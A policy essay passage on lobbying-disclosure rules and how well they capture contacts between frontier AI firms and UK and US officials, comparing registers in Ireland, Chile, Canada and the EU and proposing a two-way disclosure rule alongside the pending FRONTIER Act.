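The lists came out too late to help anyone respond to the government's agreements with frontier AI firms. In mid-December 2024 DSIT officials met Anthropic to discuss its work on AI agents and their "potential in public services". On February 14, 2025 the government and Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding on using AI in public services. The meeting became public in late March, according to UKTN (2025), about six weeks after the signing. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that it would build an AI assistant for the government's main website.

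OpenAI signed its own memorandum in July 2025, four days after Tech.eu reported on Kyle's meetings from January to March. The two sides would have been settling the terms between April and June, and on the usual schedule, the list of meetings for those months came out after the signing. The government published both memorandums, which are not legally binding, but not the drafts or negotiation notes, so the public does not know which terms the firms proposed or what officials turned down.

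A rejected idea leaked in August 2025, when the Guardian reported that Kyle and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving everyone in the UK access to the paid version of ChatGPT, at a possible cost of £2 billion. Kyle reportedly never took it very seriously. A register entry that gives a meeting's purpose in a few words would be unlikely to reveal such a proposal.

Records requests can add detail, but some bodies have refused them. A requester asked DSIT on April 8, 2025 about several of Kyle's technology meetings and received some of the briefing papers on June 5, including one for a meeting with Nick Clegg, then of Meta (DSIT (2025)). In April 2026 Ofcom, which regulates online safety, declined to disclose its meetings with US technology companies, saying that this could harm relations with the United States (Figueiredo (2026), *Disclosing meetings with US tech companies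 could harm UK-US ties, Ofcom says*).

### Advisers, employees and text messages

Political advisers are the most important omission from the UK meeting lists. Varun Chandra, business adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister, held 16 meetings with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. They discussed AI, regulation and the Trump administration. The government did not have to declare any of the meetings, according to Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks*. At one, Chandra offered to help an executive see the prime minister, according to a Guardian report carried by Hiru News. This isn't evidence that the companies chose Chandra to stay off the lists, since an adviser that close to the prime minister was worth meeting anyway.

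A separate register covers lobbyists, but only consultants who contact ministers or the top civil servants for paying clients. Employees who lobby for their own company, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's London staff, don't have to register. In 2020 David Cameron, a former prime minister who worked for the finance company Greensill Capital, texted ministers, including the chancellor, to ask for access to a pandemic loan program. The Treasury refused the request, and the messages became public only after the company collapsed in 2021. The registrar concluded that Cameron had no duty to register because he was an employee.

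Priti Patel resigned as the UK's international development secretary in November 2017 after the press revealed a series of meetings with Israeli politicians that Patel had not properly disclosed to the government. The disclosure rule gave the prime minister grounds to act, but the evidence came from reporters. Patel's meetings also amounted to private diplomacy, which is more serious than forgetting to list a meeting with a company.

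### Ireland and Chile

Ireland's 2015 lobbying law covers the gap exposed by the Cameron case by requiring larger companies to report lobbying by their own employees. Companies must file within 21 days of the end of each four-month period and state the result they want, which most registers do not require.

Lobbying.ie's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd. (OpenAI)* page records one return with two virtual meetings, on January 13 and March 18. It lists the officials OpenAI lobbied, with a note that each may have attended only one of the meetings. The return was due on May 21, more than four months after the January meeting, so it would have come too late for a rival to respond to the company's arguments that winter.

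Ireland's lobbying law made former ministers wait a year before lobbying their old colleagues, unless they got permission. When Michael D'Arcy, a former junior finance minister, became head of an investment industry group in 2020 without asking for permission, the ethics commission had no power to penalise him. Parliament added fines of up to €25,000 in 2023.

Chile's 2014 law requires officials to record their meetings with lobbyists, and they can face fines of up to a few thousand US dollars. Officials must also give equal treatment to people who request meetings on the same subject. This rule is an unusually direct attempt to make access fairer, since most registers only make unfair access visible to the public.

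The law has not stopped officials from meeting executives off the record. In January 2024 the Chilean news outlet CIPER revealed that several ministers had met business leaders at the home of the lobbyist Pablo Zalaquett without recording the meetings. They argued over whether these gatherings counted as lobbying. The case does not show whether the law led to such private meetings, because nobody systematically recorded them before 2014.

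The same lack of earlier records affects most evidence on whether registers work. No published study appears to have shown that the Irish or Chilean law made access more balanced or changed a decision.

Researchers might be able to compare meetings before and after the Commission's 2025 extension, because EU law lets people request documents such as heads of unit's calendars from 2024. Nobody has made such a comparison for the Dodd–Frank logs. If business groups' share of meetings fell, researchers would still need to check emails and the calendars of policy officers below heads of unit, which the rule doesn't cover.

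## Which rules reach frontier AI contacts, and how a new rule could be written

Congress and the agencies built the US disclosure rules around committees, agency records, pending regulations and paid lobbyists. Frontier AI firms and officials did much of their business in 2026 by other means. Three contacts show how much the rules catch:

- the phone calls around May 21, when Trump postponed signing the AI executive order
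- the edits that firms sent to the draft voluntary framework in late July, along with the August 4 briefing
- the warnings about weak cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government before their announcement on December 5

### Three contacts and six rules

| Rule | May phone calls | Edits and August 4 briefing | Cryptography warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACA | Not covered: each caller advised Trump individually | Arguable: depends on whether officials wanted the firms' joint advice | Not covered: separate warnings, no group |
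| FOIA | Not covered: the president is not an agency | Covered, though officials can claim exemptions | Arguable: the National Security Agency can refuse to confirm that records exist |
| Visitor logs | Not covered: a call passes no gate | Arguable: the briefing only, and the White House keeps its own logs closed | Not covered: no known visit |
| Ex parte rules | Not covered: no agency proceeding | Not covered: no proposal or docket | Not covered: no proceeding |
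| OIRA log | Not covered: the president is not an agency | Not covered: officials never sent OIRA the framework | Not covered: no regulation |
| LDA | Arguable: a lobbying contact, but the callers were probably not lobbyists | Arguable: the topic at most, and written answers to officials' questions are exempt | Arguable: a bare warning is not lobbying, but a reply to the request for a pause might be |

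The rules clearly cover one of the 18 combinations. The firms' edits are records of the agencies that received them, and a requester now has enough detail to ask for them. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent their edits in late July, so agency staff could search for three company names over about two weeks.

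Whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act reaches the framework talks depends partly on what happened at the August 4 meeting. The White House had announced on August 3 that the framework was complete, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the companies as reviewing a current draft. If officials were still collecting changes from everyone there, a plaintiff could argue that they wanted the group's advice. The argument would be hard to win, since one meeting does not give a group a fixed membership. Even the guest list is uncertain, since Forlini's sources added Microsoft and several smaller companies to the large firms that other reporters had named.

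### What Canada's register or an FCC note would have shown

If the May callers had phoned a Canadian prime minister, their companies would have had until June 15 to report the date, the official and the general subject, but only for calls the companies had arranged in advance. The reports would not have shown what time Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump, because the Canadian form requires the date but not the hour. David Sacks might not have had to report at all, because the Canadian law covers people who are paid to lobby.

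A note like the Federal Communications Commission's would have been more useful. The company would have had to file it by Friday, May 22, for a call on Wednesday night. The deadline for a Thursday call would have been Tuesday, May 26, because of Memorial Day. Either way, supporters of the order could have read the callers' arguments a week before Trump signed it on June 2. The note would not give the hour of the call either, but a caller who claimed to have spoken to Trump afterward would have trouble explaining a note that urged him not to sign.

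Canada's monthly reports would have included neither the edits to the framework, because they leave out written messages, nor the August 4 briefing, because officials convened it. The FCC's rule would put the edits in the public file, with any trade secrets blacked out. Neither system would have exposed the cryptography warnings. The FCC's rule exempts contacts involving classified information from public notice, and Canada's doesn't cover a company that only reports a flaw, because it isn't asking for a policy. A strict rule about policy requests can therefore avoid exposing the most sensitive of the three contacts.

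### Which decisions should trigger disclosure

A new rule could apply only to regulations. Officials know what a regulation is, each one already has a docket, and courts have interpreted the term for decades. But this rule would have missed all three contacts, and it would give officials and firms another reason to avoid writing regulations.

Adding executive orders to the rule would cover the May calls. It would also extend the rule to the president's office, where the legal objections are strongest.

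Voluntary agreements are harder to define, since almost any talk with a company could lead to one. A workable rule might apply once an official shows a company draft text or asks for comments on it. It would cover every exchange over the framework's wording but not general conversations about AI. Starting at the draft stage matters because the framework never had a proposal stage.

The case for disclosure is strongest for decisions about a single company's model, such as the June 12 directive to Anthropic or the later request that OpenAI stagger its release. These decisions resemble rulings in formal hearings, where the law already bans private contacts. A company that loses its product for 18 days has a stronger claim to know who spoke against it than the public has to know who commented on a framework.

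The rule also has to identify who must report. It could use the definition of a "large frontier developer" in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate the largest developers. The definition covers a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would exempt small developers, but it might also exempt a venture investor such as Sacks, or a chipmaker or cloud provider with a large stake in the outcome. It would be safer to base the duty on the decision being discussed, so that anyone who speaks for a company about it has to report.

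### Who files, and what goes in the note

Companies know what they argued and can write it down quickly. The FCC estimates 45 minutes per notice, so a firm with 200 reportable contacts a year would spend about 150 hours on the notices. But a company can describe its own request blandly or leave out the meeting. It is easier to make officials file, because the president or a department head can order it without a new law. Officials also have less time, though, and may have their own reasons for vagueness, as the UK's entry "to discuss AI infrastructure" suggests.

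It would be best for both the company and the official to file. The company could write the note and the official could confirm or correct it, which would catch mistakes like those found in about one in nine of the Canadian reports that officials checked. Joint filing would also make a meeting harder to hide.

The note should separate three kinds of information, because they carry different risks:

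| Information | Example | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Fact of the contact | Company, official, date, decision discussed | Within two business days, unless an official outside the talks approves a short delay |
| Policy requests | A proposal to exempt open models from review | On the same schedule, with confidential passages blacked out |
| Sensitive technical content | How to exploit an unpatched flaw | After a fix, or never |

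Voters may need only the first row, but competitors and civil society groups need the second to reply. Publishing policy requests need not hurt a firm. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive openly urged Congress to reject pre-release approvals of models and instead fund testing at the Commerce Department (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

Officials also make requests of firms. The administration asked OpenAI to limit a release, and the National Security Agency reportedly asked two labs to pause their cryptography research. A note that recorded only what companies wanted would miss both, so the note should list requests in either direction. It should also name the legal authority an official relies on. According to Gioino, five Democratic senators asked in August for that authority, the standards for judging a model a security risk, and the names of the agencies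 that decide.

### How fast

Suppose a firm sent its edits to the framework on Monday, July 27, five days before the August 1 deadline. These are the dates when an outsider could have read the edits if each existing system's timetable applied to the text itself.

| Timetable borrowed from | Publication |
|---|---|
| FCC, two business days | July 29 |
| European Commission, two weeks | August 10 |
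| Canada, the 15th of the next month | August 15 |
| Ireland, 21 days after a four-month period | September 21 |
| US lobbying reports, 20 days after the quarter | October 20 |
| Obama's visitor logs, 90 to 120 days | October 25 to November 24 |
| United Kingdom, about three months after the quarter | Late December |

Only the fastest would have beaten the deadline, and it would have left three days for a reply. A short filing deadline therefore needs a waiting period. Officials could, for example, wait ten days after the last note before releasing a final text. That would have been a modest delay for a framework that took two months to write.

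In a real emergency, such as a released model helping people break into power stations, an official shouldn't have to wait for comments before acting. The notes could come out two days after the action, and the order could expire unless officials renewed it on the public record.

### What happens to those who don't file

Fines are the obvious penalty, and the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation for each day a developer fails to meet its reporting duties. But fines deter little without enforcement, as the lobbying law shows. Enforcement is difficult partly because the Justice Department answers to the same president whose aides took the meeting. The bill would partly avoid this problem by also letting state attorneys general sue, though the US attorney general could take over their cases. A disclosure rule could include the same provision.

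The European Commission refuses to meet organizations that won't register. It can enforce this penalty without a court, and companies value the meetings they would lose. But no sensible official would turn away a warning about a dangerous flaw because the caller had not registered, so the penalty can only apply to policy meetings.

A third option is a rule that affects the decision itself. It could require officials to ignore undisclosed proposals, or to reopen a decision when an undisclosed contact comes to light. California's regulator reopened the San Onofre nuclear plant settlement for this reason, and the revised deal saved customers far more than the company paid in fines. The risk of losing what a meeting won would matter to a company deciding whether to hide it.

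### Would firms stop warning the government?

The main objection to any such rule is that firms will tell officials less. Officials want to hear as early as possible from a company that finds a weakness in widely used encryption, but the company has to trust that its message will stay private.

Publication has not ended prompt reporting in the US nuclear industry. Plant operators must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about emergencies within an hour, and about many lesser events within four or eight hours. The commission posts most of these notices on its website and holds back details that would help an attacker. But reporting is a condition of the operators' licenses, so this example supports publishing mandatory reports more strongly than publishing voluntary ones.

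Aviation's reporting system is a closer match for voluntary warnings, and it supports the objection. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes names before publishing anything. The Federal Aviation Administration chose NASA to run the system because it expected people to report more freely to a body that could not punish them.

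Congress has largely chosen secrecy for reports of cyber incidents. Once its regulations are in force, a 2022 law will require companies that run critical infrastructure to report major incidents within 72 hours. It exempts the reports from FOIA and ex parte rules and limits their use in lawsuits. The public gets anonymized summaries. The FRONTIER Act follows the same pattern for AI, with confidential reports within 72 hours and, starting by January 2028, a yearly summary that omits company names. Such a summary may help researchers track dangers, but it can't show which firm asked for what.

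Delayed publication has worked in two settings close to frontier AI. Since 2023 listed companies have had to announce a serious cyber incident within four business days of judging it material. The US attorney general, not the company, decides whether to postpone the announcement for national security or public safety, normally by 30 days at a time and for up to 120 days in all. In 2025 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, began a trial in which it announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw to a named company. It gives the product and the date but withholds the technical details, usually for up to 90 days.

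The cryptography warnings could have been handled the same way. An official with no part in the talks would have approved a delay in disclosing even that the contact had happened. The delay would have ended with the joint statement on December 5, and only the mathematics would have stayed secret after that.

The reply is weaker when a warning and a policy request come in the same call. In June, Amazon told officials about the flaw in Anthropic's model. Its technical report could have stayed private, but Anthropic needed to know who had complained and what they had asked for to be able to answer. Yet if Amazon had expected to be named, it might not have called. One compromise is to tell the affected company at once and the public later.

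Firms could also misuse the exception by labeling ordinary policy requests as security matters. The FRONTIER Act has a check on this for the reports that developers publish. A developer may black out passages for security reasons, but it has to describe each kind of redaction, give a reason, keep the full text for five years and send the government a complete copy. Another provision lets a developer that has released a model only under confidentiality postpone its report on that model until the first ordinary release. Applying these provisions to contacts would let a later reader see that something was missing and roughly why.

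On balance, the objection justifies keeping technical content secret and delaying disclosure that some contacts took place. But it doesn't justify hiding a company's opinion about how long a review should last or which models it should cover, since an attacker gains nothing from knowing that a firm asked for 14 days instead of 90.

### Legal limits

The president is the hardest official to cover, as the FACA cases showed, but Congress has some power to do so. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that put former president Nixon's papers under government control. The Court asked whether the law kept the executive branch from doing its work and whether an important need justified the intrusion.

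Executive privilege, a related limit, protects communications that help a president make decisions. In 1997 the federal appeals court in Washington extended it to advice that senior White House aides solicit and receive. The claim to privilege is therefore weaker for a company's unsolicited call than for an opinion the chief of staff requested. The privilege belongs to the president, not the company, and a strong enough need for the information can override it.

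Putting the duty on firms would therefore be safer than putting it on the president. The lobbying law already makes companies report that they lobbied the White House, and requiring them to add a date, a name and a summary would be a smaller step than ordering the president to publish a call log. The White House could still argue that the summary exposes advice it had sought, so in those cases Congress might have to require firms to report only that the contact took place.

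Firms have a right to petition the government, but no general right to do so in secret. The Supreme Court upheld a lobbying disclosure law in 1954, after reading it narrowly. In 2021 it struck down a California demand for the names of charities' major donors because the state was collecting far more than it used. A rule that covered only companies' paid representatives, on listed decisions, would be much less vulnerable to a legal challenge than one that covered every citizen who wrote to an official about AI.

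It is a crime for a federal employee to publish trade secrets without legal authority. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises a company confidentiality and then discloses its data. A rule should therefore say in advance what will become public, and let firms submit a second copy with trade secrets removed. A disclosure rule cannot release properly classified material, but it could require officials to publish the unclassified part of a conversation that also covered classified matters. Applying that requirement to the National Security Agency would require Congress to amend the agency's own secrecy statute.

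### What officials could do without Congress

| Measure | Who can adopt it |
|---|---|
| Publish White House visitor logs and a list of outside callers | The president |
| Log every meeting with an AI firm about a draft, as the Dodd–Frank regulators did | A department head |
| Refuse policy meetings to firms that file no public note | The president or a department head |
| Publish the firms' edits to the framework, minus trade secrets | The departments that hold them |
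| Require firms to file, with fines | Congress |
| Make the waiting period enforceable in court | Congress |
| Let excluded companies and groups sue | Congress |

The first four could begin quickly. A successor could end the first three just as quickly, as Trump did with the visitor logs in 2017, but could not withdraw edits that had already been published. The Treasury could publish the edits to the voluntary framework after asking the firms to mark their trade secrets, though the White House would have to tolerate it.

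Individual firms could act even sooner. Nothing known about the August 4 briefing stops Anthropic, OpenAI or Google from publishing the edits they sent in July. A company that did so alone might annoy the White House, which is a good argument for a rule that applies to all of them.

### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed current federal proposal on frontier AI. Representative Jay Obernolte (R-CA) introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it grew out of work with Representative Lori Trahan (D-MA). It would require developers to publish safety plans and reports on new models and to pay for outside audits. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no duty for firms or officials to disclose their contacts with each other.

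The bill would still make more of those contacts public, because it moves decisions into procedures that already have disclosure rules. A new under secretary of commerce would have to publish a proposal and take comments before setting the minimum requirements for safety plans. Firms' written arguments would then normally go in a docket, and OIRA would log any meetings it held during a review, but talks before the proposal would stay private.

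The bill would also change emergency action. The commerce secretary could restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would lapse after 45 days, and Congress would receive a copy of every order. Trahan's summary describes this as the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds. An order like the June directive would have to state its basis, though the bill would not require it to mention a call from Amazon. An official who cited a different ground, such as ordinary export control, might avoid the procedure.

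It is unlikely to pass this year. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) had reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models and hold a committee vote that month. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, dies and would have to be reintroduced.

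Much of the opposition concerns state law. The bill would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, a provision aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. An earlier, broader draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats, labor unions and consumer advocates objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

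Two other bills would give the government more power over models. A 2025 proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A House bill from July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Either bill would make a disclosure rule more valuable, because firms would have more reason to lobby the officials who hold these powers.

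Congress did not pass several older bills that would have required disclosure of contacts with officials. The proposed MAR-A-LAGO Act of 2017 would have required publication of visitor records for the White House and other places where the president regularly does business. Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2018 anti-corruption bill would have made lobbyists report their meetings with officials and the documents they handed over. In 2022 Senator Bill Hagerty, a Republican, proposed that officials disclose their communications with online platforms about restricting speech. His proposal comes closest to recording what officials ask of AI firms. It also came from the party that usually resists new rules on business, so a rule requiring disclosure of communications in both directions might find support in both parties.

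### Hearings and subpoenas in 2027

Congress can also obtain the record of a contact after it happens. In August, Democrats were in the minority and could do little more than write letters. House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but the testimony needed the Republican speaker's cooperation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). From January 3, Democrats will control both chambers and their committees' subpoenas.

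Congressional Democrats have said they will look at firms' dealings with the administration. Morrison Foerster's client alert *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) predicts subpoenas early in 2027, hearings with AI leaders and investigations of companies' interactions with the White House. Semafor reported in *Democrats weigh how harshly to go after firms courted by Trump* that Judiciary Committee Democrats had already written to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

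The first target is Nvidia, whose board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in late November amid questions about the company's compliance with export controls. The board said it had received "input" from senior officials. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects the responses. Warren wants to know which officials gave the input and what they said. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, asked nearly the same: "Who in our government weighed in? What did they tell the board?" A two-way disclosure rule might have given both senators this information without a hearing, if its list of covered decisions had included pressure on a company's board.

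Subpoenas to the White House may fail. Democrats say they will go to court if officials refuse to comply (Bullis 2026, *Democrats pledge ‘aggressive’ oversight agenda of Trump*). But Arnold & Porter's *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026) notes that Trump's Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute on a Democratic chair's referral and that civil suits to enforce subpoenas have been uncommon. King & Spalding, another law firm, expects agencies to resist requests and investigators to turn to private companies (*Where Do We Go From Here*).

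Companies would be the better source for the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google presumably kept the edits they sent in July, and a committee could demand copies without going through the White House, although the administration might object. The committee could also question Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks under oath about when they called Trump in May, and ask for their phone records. Morrison Foerster advises clients to assume that anything they give Congress will become public.

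A committee that obtained the edits in February 2027 would get them about six months after officials finished the framework. That is too late to affect the first version, but the edits could inform a revision or a new FRONTIER Act.
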